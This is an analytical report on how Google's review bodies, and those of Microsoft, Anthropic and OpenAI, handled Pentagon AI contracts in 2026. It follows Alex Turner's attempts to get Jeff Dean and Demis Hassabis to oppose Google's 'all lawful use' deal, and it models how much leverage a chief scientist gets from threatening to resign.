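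Kaplan would therefore have good grounds to object to a contract that exposed a dangerous model to theft or helped an untrustworthy customer with biological weapons. He would have much weaker grounds to object to a contract for profiling US residents, no matter how wrong he thought it was. An autonomous weapon might count as a catastrophic risk if it were powerful enough, but an ordinary armed drone almost certainly would not.

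The officer also has less power over contracts than over models. He approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, but he only reviews contracts, and the policy does not specify what happens if a contract fails that review. A contract might still need his approval if it required a new deployment. The chief executive can't easily lower the standard to let a contract through, because he and the officer propose changes to the policy together and the board has to approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

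Anthropic's staff can use the same policy to object. They can report a suspected breach anonymously to the officer or to another recipient, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. This is a better channel than Google staff seem to have had, but it covers only breaches of the policy. An employee could not use it to object to a surveillance contract that they thought was immoral but lawful and consistent with the policy.

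Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is weak evidence that its contract review works. Amodei refused in order to keep the company's two red lines, neither of which is a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has stronger powers than the others and can halt a model's release, but its powers concern models rather than customers. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. It is now part of the OpenAI Foundation.

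The committee oversees safety and security in how OpenAI develops and deploys models. A contract to supply a model that OpenAI has already released does not obviously fall within that role. It might if the customer wanted a special version that refused fewer requests, or if moving the model to a classified network removed safeguards that the committee had relied on when it allowed the release. The committee could then demand new safeguards, or perhaps block the deployment. There is no public sign that it tried to do either with OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

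Staff could not count on the committee to side with them. In 2025 its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. Outsiders also can't tell how often the committee uses its powers, because Kolter declined that year to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality.

The four bodies compare as follows.

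| Body | Who appoints it | What triggers a review | Does its advice bind? | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles review | Google's management | Projects that raise concerns under the principles; unclear for sales of existing models | Not formally, as far as is known; executives decide | No; the drone review became public through Bloomberg |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | Microsoft's leadership | In 2018, customers' proposed uses of AI; now ethical questions on which leaders want advice | No; the Office of Responsible AI enforces the rules | Not for individual sales |
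| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | Major contracts, and decisions to develop or deploy models | Yes for relevant model decisions; unclear for contracts | Risk reports with redactions, but no contract reviews |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Development and release of models | Yes for releases; no stated power over contracts | No |

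None of the four review bodies has a clear, published power to veto a contract. Reviews stopped deals only when executives accepted the advice, which they seem to have found easiest when the customer had a specific use in mind.

### Why a weapons project is easier to refuse

Within one week in April 2026, the public learned that Google had refused to help build drone swarms but had agreed to supply Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware also drew this contrast. The two decisions would have looked very different to a reviewer, even though they seem inconsistent because the Pentagon could presumably use Gemini for work on drones.

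In the drone contest, the reviewers knew what the product was and what it was for. They could ask what would happen if the software got a spoken order wrong, whether a person would confirm each strike, and how many people a mistake might kill. They could then weigh those harms against the military benefits and decide.

An "all lawful use" contract gives reviewers no particular use to assess. Pentagon staff might use Gemini to summarise maintenance records, translate documents, plan missions or choose targets, and most of their uses will be routine. Suppose reviewers listed 100 likely uses and found 95 harmless and helpful. The deal as a whole would pass easily, even if they would have rejected each of the other five as a separate project. The 2018 list might not have ruled out the deal either, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general model.

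Reviewers also assess the deal only once, before the company signs, and the customer chooses the uses afterwards. The reviewers could keep control if each new kind of use needed their approval, but Google's terms give the company no such veto, and Google may never learn how its model is used on a classified network. Turner makes a similar objection to Google's current principles, arguing that the company can't weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the military will do with the model.

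A general-purpose deal might not reach the reviewers, because a company that reviews new products and custom projects could easily treat the sale of an existing model as routine. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Google reviewed the Pentagon agreement against the AI Principles.

Money and politics probably account for part of the difference too. When Google left the drone contest, it gave up at most a share of a $100 million prize and could still sell the Pentagon other things. Refusing the classified deal would have meant defying a customer that had just tried to punish Anthropic for holding out. Executives have more reason to overrule their reviewers when a refusal could hurt the company, but too few cases are known to separate this effect from that of a clearly described use.

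JEDI is a partial exception. It was a large contract for general-purpose cloud services, and Google said it did not bid partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google had at least as much reason to be uncertain when it signed the April 2026 deal. Even if Google stayed out of JEDI mainly because it lacked the required certifications, its explanation shows that a review can reject a general-purpose deal when the company counts unknown uses against it. The 2025 principles make such a rejection harder because reviewers now weigh foreseeable risks, and they can predict very little about what will happen on a network they have no view into.

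Reviewers could avoid much of this problem by judging the contract's terms instead of predicting how the customer will use the technology. Before the company signs, they can check whether the contract forbids mass surveillance in binding language, whether an independent party can audit compliance, and whether the company may suspend service after a breach. The company could then refuse any contract that failed these tests, even if most of the expected uses were harmless. Turner proposed a review body staffed by the chief scientist to get Google to examine its military contracts in this way.

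## What happened when Google staff asked their chief scientist to stop a Pentagon deal?

Jeff Dean could not refuse the Pentagon's terms himself, but Alex Turner thought he was the Google executive most likely to fight them. From February to April 2026, Turner tried to get him to do so. Other sources confirm the public parts of the story. The New York Times reported on the staff petition to Dean, Dean signed a court filing, and several news organisations described the contract's main terms. Turner is the only source for the private exchanges between him, Dean and Demis Hassabis, which he describes mainly in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He avoids quoting private remarks there, which is fair to the people concerned but leaves gaps at the most important moments.

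### A message about immigration contracts

Turner's campaign began with the Department of Homeland Security rather than the Pentagon. After the department's officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026, he looked into what Google sold to it. He found that ICE, its immigration enforcement agency, got Google's cloud services through intermediaries such as ITC Federal, and that the department listed Google among its suppliers of generative AI. Google replies to such criticism that immigration agents merely use commercially available cloud services. This did not reassure Turner, who thought Google should not serve ICE at all.

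Staff had already petitioned Google, and by Turner's account the company ignored them. He doubted that sit-ins, strikes or even the resignation of 100 research engineers would work any better. He reasoned that an AI company depends on a few people it can hardly replace, so ten of them might achieve more than a larger group, and perhaps one would be enough. Dean, who helped to lead Gemini, seemed to be that person. Turner recalls that Dean had also called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful" on X.

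On 9 February Turner messaged Dean that he wanted Google to stop supplying the department, and asked whether Dean shared this goal and how he could help. Dean referred him to Sundar Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian. Turner emailed the three, but none of them replied. He wrote that he had no problem with Google working for lawful administrations of either party, but that ICE had gone well beyond its legal mandate.

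Dean's advice was sound on the question of authority, but it also meant he didn't have to take up the matter himself. Turner does not say whether Dean ever raised it with any of the three. When Turner asked for a meeting to discuss what else might work, Dean agreed to have lunch a few weeks later.

### The petition to Dean

By the time they met, Turner was more worried about the Pentagon. In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Dean took Anthropic's side within hours, according to Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. On X, he endorsed a comment by Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, who had written that the last thing he wanted was for the government to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. In another post, Dean shared a 2018 open letter against autonomous weapons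 that he had signed.

So Dean's views on both red lines were public before anyone petitioned him. It was less clear what he thought Google should do if the Pentagon made the same demand of it.

Turner feared that this would happen very soon. On 26 February he posted in DeepMind's internal channel for current events. He cited press reports that Google was close to an "all lawful use" deal for classified work and had already accepted such terms for unclassified work, and he urged the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising through its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition.

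Turner addressed the petition to Dean because he expected little from another private message. He thought Dean already cared about the issue but might not feel that stopping the deal was his job, and that support from the people who worked on Google's models might change that. Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research within a day or two, with help from a few friends.

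The New York Times soon learned of the petition and reported more than 100 signatures. It probably saw an earlier version, since signatures were coming in quickly, but nobody has published the list and the higher figure is Turner's own. The employees wanted Google to adopt the same limits as Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* summarises these as no surveillance of American citizens with Gemini and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. The employees asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed these lines, and Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* also quotes that wording.

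That phrase left Dean to decide how to act. He could have argued with Pichai, lobbied Alphabet's directors, spoken out against the deal or threatened to resign, and any of these might count as using his power. It also made it hard for the signatories to judge afterwards whether he had done what they asked, since they would not have seen several of these actions.

The petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. Many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, according to a footnote that the Times reported, but they left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets this because it gave away part of what they wanted before any negotiation. Many of DeepMind's researchers work in London, so some of them may have been asking for a protection that would not cover them.

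In a separate open letter that circulated in the same days, staff from Google and OpenAI called on their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands. By Thursday evening more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed it, some anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Axios compared these figures with Alphabet's workforce of nearly 200,000. The petition to Dean was also tiny by that measure, signed by about one employee in 800 even on Turner's count. But its signatories came from the research units that build Gemini, and Google would find them harder to replace than most of its staff.

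Turner also looked for help outside the company. That week he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked the association's founder, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and spoke of polling the members if there was time. The association never held the poll or issued a statement. Turner later asked it for private introductions to decision-makers at Google but received none. This left Dean as the best-known scientist Turner had any chance of persuading.

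### Dean signs a brief for Anthropic

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in early March over the supply-chain risk designation. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, put together an amicus brief for AI professionals to sign. The signatories, many of whom worked for Anthropic's competitors, argued as experts that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. With encouragement from one of the organisers, he also approached Dean, who agreed to sign.

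This was the furthest Dean went in public. One of Google's most senior executives was openly supporting a rival against a customer that Google was negotiating with, while the company stayed silent on the case. Turner sent several memos to Google's lawyers, arguing that the company should file its own brief because the government could threaten Google in the same way the next time they disagreed. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

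However, the brief concerned Anthropic's contract. A person can believe that the government must not punish a supplier for setting limits and also that Google may accept a contract with fewer limits. Dean's signature is good evidence that he sympathised with Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that he opposed Google's own deal, and it doesn't show how hard he fought that deal.

The brief had an effect that the petitioners probably did not intend. The New York Times reported on 18 March that Google's retreat from Project Maven still worried some Pentagon officials, and a former official told the paper that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to these concerns.

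Turner writes that the negotiations hit a snag partly because of the brief, and he takes some credit for the Pentagon's hesitation because he brought in Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind signatories. The Times's anonymous sources support the claim that officials were worried, but they don't establish that this slowed the talks. Google signed about 40 days later in any case, so any delay the brief caused was short.

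Dean's public support for Anthropic might even have made the final terms worse for the objectors. A customer who fears a supplier will walk away has reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no say over how the product is used, and the Pentagon got such a contract. There is no direct evidence that officials reasoned this way, and they were demanding "all lawful use" terms from every supplier before anyone signed the brief. Still, Dean's support put pressure on the Pentagon at least as much as on Pichai, and only Pichai could have decided that Google would refuse.

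### The lunch on 17 March

Turner met Dean for lunch in Mountain View on 17 March. By then, several senior employees had signalled that they would take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did so first. Turner had used his vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and internal oversight, so that Dean would have specific demands if Pichai asked what it would take to keep him.

Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed an "all lawful use" deal. He also proposed that Dean head a new body to review military contracts, and writes that Dean "didn't take up the idea". He discloses nothing else about the conversation, so readers do not know whether Dean rejected the whole plan or only part of it, what reasons he gave, or whether he described any efforts of his own.

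Dean may have thought a threat was unnecessary. Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that the leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner did not believe them and wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in. In it he cited the company's large share of government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases, its past cooperation with ICE and the weakening of its AI Principles. He turned out to be right, but as far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers who read it.

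If Dean had heard the same assurances from people he trusted, he would have had an obvious reason to save his influence for later. This is a rather charitable guess, since Dean was much better placed than Turner to find out how the negotiations were going. But it fits with his public support for Anthropic that month, while Google was still officially undecided.

### The proposal to Hassabis

Turner next tried Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and had also signed the 2018 pledge. Turner thought Hassabis might secure some of the proposal's transparency measures, though he didn't expect him to resign over the deal. After a week of trying to reach him through managers, Turner sent him a direct message on 1 April.

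Hassabis told Turner to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the proposal. Neither replied at first. After a reminder, one of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who met him about a week later. They seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. The Pentagon's deadline for accepting its terms was 8 July, and Turner suspected Google would sign well before then. He wrote to the senior staff again, said he would accept it if they decided not to show Hassabis the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not respond.

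Turner gave a slightly different account on 5 October, when he testified remotely to the New York City Council under subpoena. According to *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026), he said that Google had signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposal. In Turner's essay, the proposal sat "unattended" until the deal was done. The two accounts are compatible if the staff had formally accepted the task but never got to it. However, the essay gives the impression that Google's policy staff ignored a proposal Hassabis had asked them to evaluate, while the testimony gives the impression that the contract negotiators moved faster than the reviewers.

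Turner never received an assessment, and none of his terms are evident in the contract. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. Contract talks with the Pentagon are confidential, and the policy staff may have had good reasons not to discuss them with a research scientist. They could have sent Hassabis their opinion without telling Turner, though Turner would presumably have heard something if Google had adopted any of it.

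The proposal probably could not have influenced the deal through this channel. Google signed less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis, but the people who reviewed the proposal expected to need months.

### The letter to Pichai and the signing

In the last weekend of April, Turner heard rumours that a deal was close. He offered to help Dean, across reporting lines if necessary, and to work through the weekend on whatever Dean thought was wise. Turner does not report any result.

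By then, other employees were preparing the open letter to Pichai, who, unlike Dean, could refuse the deal. The letter went out on Monday 27 April, and by Turner's later count over 600 people signed it, more than twice as many as had signed the petition to Dean. It made no difference, because Google amended the contract the same day. Turner heard the news at 11:45 that night.

Pichai may not have read the letter before Google signed. It came too late to show how he would have responded to 600 signatures a month earlier, but Google staff did not know until that weekend how little time they had. The press had reported in February that a deal was close, but two months of reassurance from managers may have made the danger seem less urgent to those who did not share Turner's suspicions.

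In a statement, the organisers said "Maven is not over" and promised to keep organising until Google drew "clear, enforceable lines" (The Next Web, 2026). But the 2026 deal gave staff no particular project to oppose, unlike Maven in 2018.

### What Google agreed to

The contract is not public, so outsiders know its terms mainly from press reports, which *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes. Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, gave up any veto, and agreed to help change its safety filters on request. In return, it reportedly got only a statement that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for the two purposes staff feared most.

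That statement closely follows the two red lines in the petition to Dean, so whoever drafted it presumably knew what the objectors wanted. However, it does not prohibit the uses they opposed. If the Pentagon considered a surveillance programme lawful and operationally necessary, Google could point out that the parties had not intended such a use, but it could not stop the programme.

The wording has other gaps. Like the petition, it refers only to "domestic" mass surveillance, which leaves out people in the rest of the world. The phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would not discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it. The passages that have become public also do not define how much oversight is "appropriate". Most people would be satisfied if an officer approved each target, but the Pentagon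 might accept one officer approving a list of several hundred at a time.

The duty to help change the safety filters attracted less attention than the "should not" wording but could matter more in practice. Models such as Gemini are trained to refuse some requests, and companies add filters that block others. These safeguards would be the last obstacle to harmful use on a network that Google cannot monitor. Such a term can have innocent reasons, since a military analyst may need to ask about explosives or poisons and a model that refused would be useless to them. But the term apparently does not limit Google's help to such cases.

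Turner had expected Google to sign, but he was surprised by how little the contract conceded to the objectors. In a post on X, which Fortune (2026) quoted a week after the signing, he called the language "aspirational" and the deal "shameful". Judging from the press reports, his description of the terms is accurate.

### How Google defended the deal

Google told its staff that the arrangement used industry-standard terms and was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Other companies had indeed accepted similar terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the eight agreements announced on 1 May a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. He said the companies supported the military "for all lawful use cases".

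His remark suggests that the Pentagon valued the agreements partly as a way to isolate Anthropic. It also slightly weakens Google's defence that the terms were standard. They were standard because the largest suppliers, including Google, had all agreed to them within a few months. A company can normally cite experience in support of an industry standard, but hardly anyone had run such models on classified networks under these terms.

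Hassabis had offered a broader argument in an interview after Google revised its AI Principles in 2025. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. That work, he said, would also help Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. Turner replied that this argument does not justify the particular contract Google signed, because even someone who wants the United States to have the best military AI could offer it for missile defence, logistics and intelligence work while refusing to supply it for autonomous targeting. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would probably have rejected such an offer. Google would then have had to decide whether to give up the contract.

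Google says that it applies its own controls to public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). It may well do so before it signs a contract, but such controls can do little afterwards on a closed military network.

### Who resigned

The deal did not cause a mass departure. Turner writes that he stopped being able to work after Google signed, and he left on 9 June. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was still unemployed when he published his essay in July. He then knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

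René Mayrhofer, the Android security director, was more senior than Turner but did not work on Gemini. According to Collins, he felt the decision to leave had become "unavoidable". Turner understood that Mayrhofer would work out his notice until August.

Sofia Liguori resigned later, in October, nearly six months after news of the Pentagon deal. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through the grid, and began to doubt the company when she learned about its cloud contract with Israel. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon news, using sick leave and holiday. In a letter to her colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society on balance. The Pentagon deal was an important reason for her resignation, but she also objected to Google's work for Israel and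 to the race to build AI agents.

According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that month that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Without names or numbers, it is hard to tell how many there were or whether the contract was their main reason. Only a handful of the more than 600 people who signed the letter have publicly tied their resignation to the deal. At least 12 employees left Google over Project Maven, although it was a far smaller contract.

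Resignations are an incomplete measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that three current DeepMind employees and one former one named a bruising internal fight over defence contracts among the lab's troubles, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent colleagues. People who are unhappy for several reasons may leave without mentioning the Pentagon, and a researcher with an offer from a competitor has little to gain from publicly criticising their old employer.

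### Dean's departure

Dean left Google on 5 August 2026, 100 days after the company signed the deal and three weeks after Turner published his essay. He had been there for 27 years. Three other well-known researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went with him to found a start-up called Discovery Loop, according to Fortune (2026).

Turner acknowledged that "no public information" connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal, although the timing could suggest a protest and Turner updated his essay to say that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving. In an article that Turner quotes, Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to persuade the four of them to stay, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Google's investment in the new company also makes a protest less likely, because people who resign on principle do not usually take their former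 employer's money, and employers seldom offer it.

Researchers also had other reasons to leave. Current and former staff told Fortune that people were going because of generous offers from competitors, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some also felt that commercial work on Gemini was crowding out long-term science. Dean seems to have come closest to criticising Google in his comment to The New York Times about decisions that were not purely financial. He could have meant military contracts or, just as easily, scientific projects that would take years to pay off.

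Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked when Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive the same day, and did not know whether he had been promoted or demoted. He became Alphabet's chief scientist. For objectors, this meant that the title Dean had held now belonged to someone who had co-written the announcement dropping Google's pledge against weapons.

### Did Dean object in private?

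Dean may have argued against the deal in meetings Turner never heard about, or he may have said nothing. Turner guesses that Dean did not threaten to resign. He argues that if Dean had, the contract would contain at least some binding limits, because losing him would hurt Google too much.

This inference is reasonable but not very strong. Google could have signed the same contract if Dean had objected without threatening anything, or if he had made a threat and Pichai had decided that angering the Pentagon would be worse. Turner himself reports that an unnamed senior person worked hard to stop the deal. Those efforts had no visible effect on the terms either, so the lack of binding limits cannot show that nobody senior fought for them. The lack of limits is better evidence against a threat to resign than against ordinary objections, since Dean stayed for another three months after Google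 signed.

Pichai and Dean both know whether Dean objected, but neither appears to have disclosed it publicly. The staff who asked Dean to do everything in his power can confirm that he posted on X and signed a brief for another company, but they cannot find out what he did about Google's Pentagon deal.

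## How much leverage does a chief scientist have?

In a summary of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner argues that Jeff Dean could have forced Google to accept restrictions on its Pentagon deal or drop it by telling the company he would leave over an unethical deal. Dean had no known authority over the contract, so he would have had to rely on informal leverage. He had more of it than almost anyone else who works on AI, but it is far from clear that he had enough.

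### Where the leverage comes from

The most important source of a chief scientist's leverage is being hard to replace. Dean was one of two people with the rank of senior fellow, Google's highest technical honour, according to Siegler's *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*. He also led Gemini with Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer. Google has paid large sums for such people. In 2024 it brought Shazeer back from his start-up through a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, according to Kahn's (2026) *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*. Shazeer left again for OpenAI less than two years later.

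A chief scientist may also have a following among the staff. Google employees joke, for example, that Dean writes code faster than other people can read it. About 250 researchers petitioned him over the Pentagon deal. A following makes a chief scientist's departure more damaging to the company because others may leave too. Three well-known researchers left with Dean in August.

Dean probably had good access to Google's founders as well as to Pichai. He joined the company when it was tiny, and Sergey Brin came out of retirement to help with its AI work, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google, said in April 2025 that he knew Brin disliked military uses of AI. Brin and Larry Page together control Alphabet, so if Brin still felt this way, Dean might have got further with him than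 with Pichai. There is no public sign that Dean appealed to Brin.

Chief scientists can keep their access more easily if they don't fight the chief executive too often. Demis Hassabis has defended this approach. He told his biographer that after Pichai refused his request for a separate legal structure for DeepMind, he put his effort into building trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for every contract, and the Pentagon deal still had no binding limits. This is a good objection, though quiet influence leaves little evidence. Google left the drone-swarm contest in February after an ethics review, and nobody outside the company knows whether Hassabis or Dean influenced that decision.

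Finally, a respected scientist can embarrass the company in public. Dean wrote on X in February that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. After that, Google could hardly dismiss the concern as a misunderstanding by junior staff. But it could still sign the contract, and there are limits to how much a serving executive can criticise the company. Hinton resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has openly criticised Google for dropping its pledge against weapons. But he no longer has a position inside the company, and his criticism had no visible effect on the deal.

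Some evidence also suggests that Google's researchers lose out to its sales side even when their own work suffers. Many are frustrated that they can't get enough of Google's AI chips while Google Cloud sells the same chips to competitors such as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. It is not known how hard Dean fought over this, and the chip sales are presumably worth far more than the Pentagon contract. Still, if the people who build Gemini can't get the chips they need, they may also struggle to block a sale for ethical reasons.

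### When a threat to resign should work

Turner wanted Dean to go beyond persuasion and threaten to leave. A simple model helps to show when this might work. Suppose the chief executive compares signing the deal with refusing it, entirely in terms of money:

- If he signs, the company gains the value of the deal, V. But it may lose the scientist, which would cost it L. If he believes that the scientist will leave with probability p, the expected loss is p × L.
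- If he refuses, the scientist stays, but the government may retaliate, for example with a supply-chain risk designation like Anthropic's. R is the expected cost of this.

Signing is therefore worth V − p × L, and refusing is worth −R. Refusing is the better choice when

**p × L > V + R**

Nobody outside Google knows the real values, so this example assumes that V is $0.2 billion, the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Google, and that L is $20 billion. If the chief executive expects no retaliation (R = 0), p need only exceed 1% (0.2 / 20), so even a vague worry that the scientist might leave should be enough to stop the deal. But if R is $10 billion, p must exceed 51%, which means the chief executive must think the scientist is more likely to leave than to stay.

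Other assumptions give very different results, with V still at $0.2 billion:

| Loss if the scientist leaves (L) | Expected cost of retaliation (R) | The threat works if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 51% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | No value is high enough |
| $2.7 billion | $0 | 7% |
| $2.7 billion | $10 billion | No value is high enough |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

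A chief scientist's leverage depends on whether the chief executive fears losing the scientist more than he fears the government. The size of the contract hardly matters. Turner seems to have understood this, since he hoped Google might care more about its AI programme than about retaliation from Donald Trump. But he had also written a memo explaining why Google was likely to give in to pressure, and the same reasons suggest that R was large.

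The chief scientist can do the most to raise p. Dean was well placed to do so because he was rich, his reputation was secure, and any technology company would have hired him. He had also signed the 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean had therefore already agreed, in a sense, to quit if Google signed an "all lawful use" deal.

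But Pichai had reasons to be sceptical. Dean had been at Google for most of his career and had a job that suited him extremely well. Both he and Hassabis had also stayed after February 2025, when Google dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons. That change didn't by itself break the pledge they had signed, but staying probably made a resignation over weapons look less likely. Turner argues similarly about the Pentagon deal that if people who sign a pledge do nothing when their company appears to cross the line, nobody will take their next commitment as seriously.

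Dean could have made a threat more credible by announcing it publicly, because he would have looked foolish if he had then stayed. But a public threat might also have increased R. The Pentagon already worried that Google's staff might make the company back out of military work, and a public threat would have made it harder for Pichai to present a refusal as an ordinary business decision.

### What the simple model leaves out

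The model assumes that the scientist will stay if the company refuses the deal. This may well be wrong, since Dean left 100 days after Google signed the deal, apparently for other reasons. The chief executive should therefore consider how much signing would increase the scientist's chance of leaving. If Pichai thought that Dean had a 70% chance of leaving if Google signed and a 30% chance if it refused, refusing would reduce the risk by only 40 percentage points, less than the 51 required when R is $10 billion. A scientist who is already tempted by a start-up can believably threaten to leave, but can offer less assurance of staying if the company refuses the deal.

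A chief executive who dropped a contract to keep Dean from quitting might also expect the next senior researcher to threaten to quit over something else, which is another reason to keep the contract. Turner acknowledges in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a chief scientist can't keep getting what they want by threatening to quit.

However, the scientist could ask for limits on the deal instead of demanding that the company refuse it. Suppose Dean had asked only for binding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that this would have added $1 billion to the expected cost of retaliation. If Google still got the contract, it would not lose V, and p would only have to exceed 5%. Turner's 25-page proposal was roughly meant to secure such limits, because he worried that a vague demand would produce a bad contract that merely looked better. He included some less important provisions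 that Dean could give up in negotiations.

A modest demand might have cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms in its Pentagon deal, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings on request. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon had already accepted a term that would have improved Google's deal. Dean probably had a much better chance of winning a term like this than of stopping the deal.

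### Share prices and the cost of losing Dean

The $20 billion figure for L is only a guess. One way to check it is to look at what Google has paid for a comparable person. Its $2.7 billion deal for Shazeer, which also brought in a team of researchers and a licence to his start-up's technology, suggests that L might be far below $20 billion. But a company may pay much less to hire someone than it would lose without them.

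The other way to estimate L is from Alphabet's share price on 5 August 2026, when Google announced that Dean was leaving. The shares fell by about 4% (Cai, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*), which cut the company's market value by more than $180 billion (刘 and 吕, 2026, *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*). If the whole fall were due to losing Dean, L would be nine times the assumed figure, and a threat would work at a p of about 6% even with R at $10 billion.

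But the fall is weak evidence about Dean, because investors got several pieces of bad news at once. Google announced the same day that Hassabis was giving up his post as DeepMind's chief executive, and news of Dean's departure broke minutes after staff heard, so it is practically impossible to separate the two effects. A Google spokesperson said the moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, but that doesn't separate their effects, since investors reacted to both. Dean also left with Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, who was Google's only other senior fellow. With Shazeer already gone, Gemini had lost all three of its leaders in two months.

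Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had also missed three release deadlines, and Nolan found that DeepMind engineers blamed the company for neglecting AI coding. Investors may have taken the departures as a sign that Google's problems were worse than they had thought. If so, part of the fall reflected problems that would have existed even if Dean had stayed.

Alphabet's shares had a similar fall in June, after Shazeer announced that he was going to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was joining Anthropic. The shares closed down around 5% on 22 June, their worst day since May 2025, wiping out about $264 billion in market value, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. This makes it more plausible that investors care about losing famous researchers. However, Alphabet also faced new regulatory trouble at the time, according to IBTimes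 UK's *Google Stock Dips as Alphabet Loses Top AI Talents*, and unlike Dean, both men were going to direct competitors.

A more basic problem is that one day's trading could not have shown whether losing Dean cost Google $20 billion or almost nothing, even without Hassabis or the delayed models. Alphabet was worth about $4.5 trillion in August, so a $20 billion loss would lower its share price by less than half a per cent, and the shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day.

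The August fall may also understate the harm a protest resignation would have done to Google. Dean left on good terms, and Google invested in his company and will supply it with computing power. If he had resigned in April and blamed the Pentagon deal, Google would have had no partnership with him, and some of the 250 petitioners might have followed him. Google might also have been less prepared in April to continue developing Gemini without him. By August, Koray Kavukcuoglu was already leading development of the next version, Gemini 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

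People at Google would have differed in how much they valued keeping its senior scientists. Leaders in Google Cloud cheered when Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis because they expected him to help them sell more AI, a source with direct knowledge told Cai. Pichai had to weigh such views too, and he had to do so in April, before either fall in the share price. A chief executive who faces a similar threat today has at least some reason to fear the market's reaction.

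### Why a group may be weaker than one person

A threat to leave by ten senior people can be less reliable than a threat by one, if it works only when all ten hold firm. Suppose each holds firm with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For that chance to reach 80%, each person would have to be about 98% reliable.

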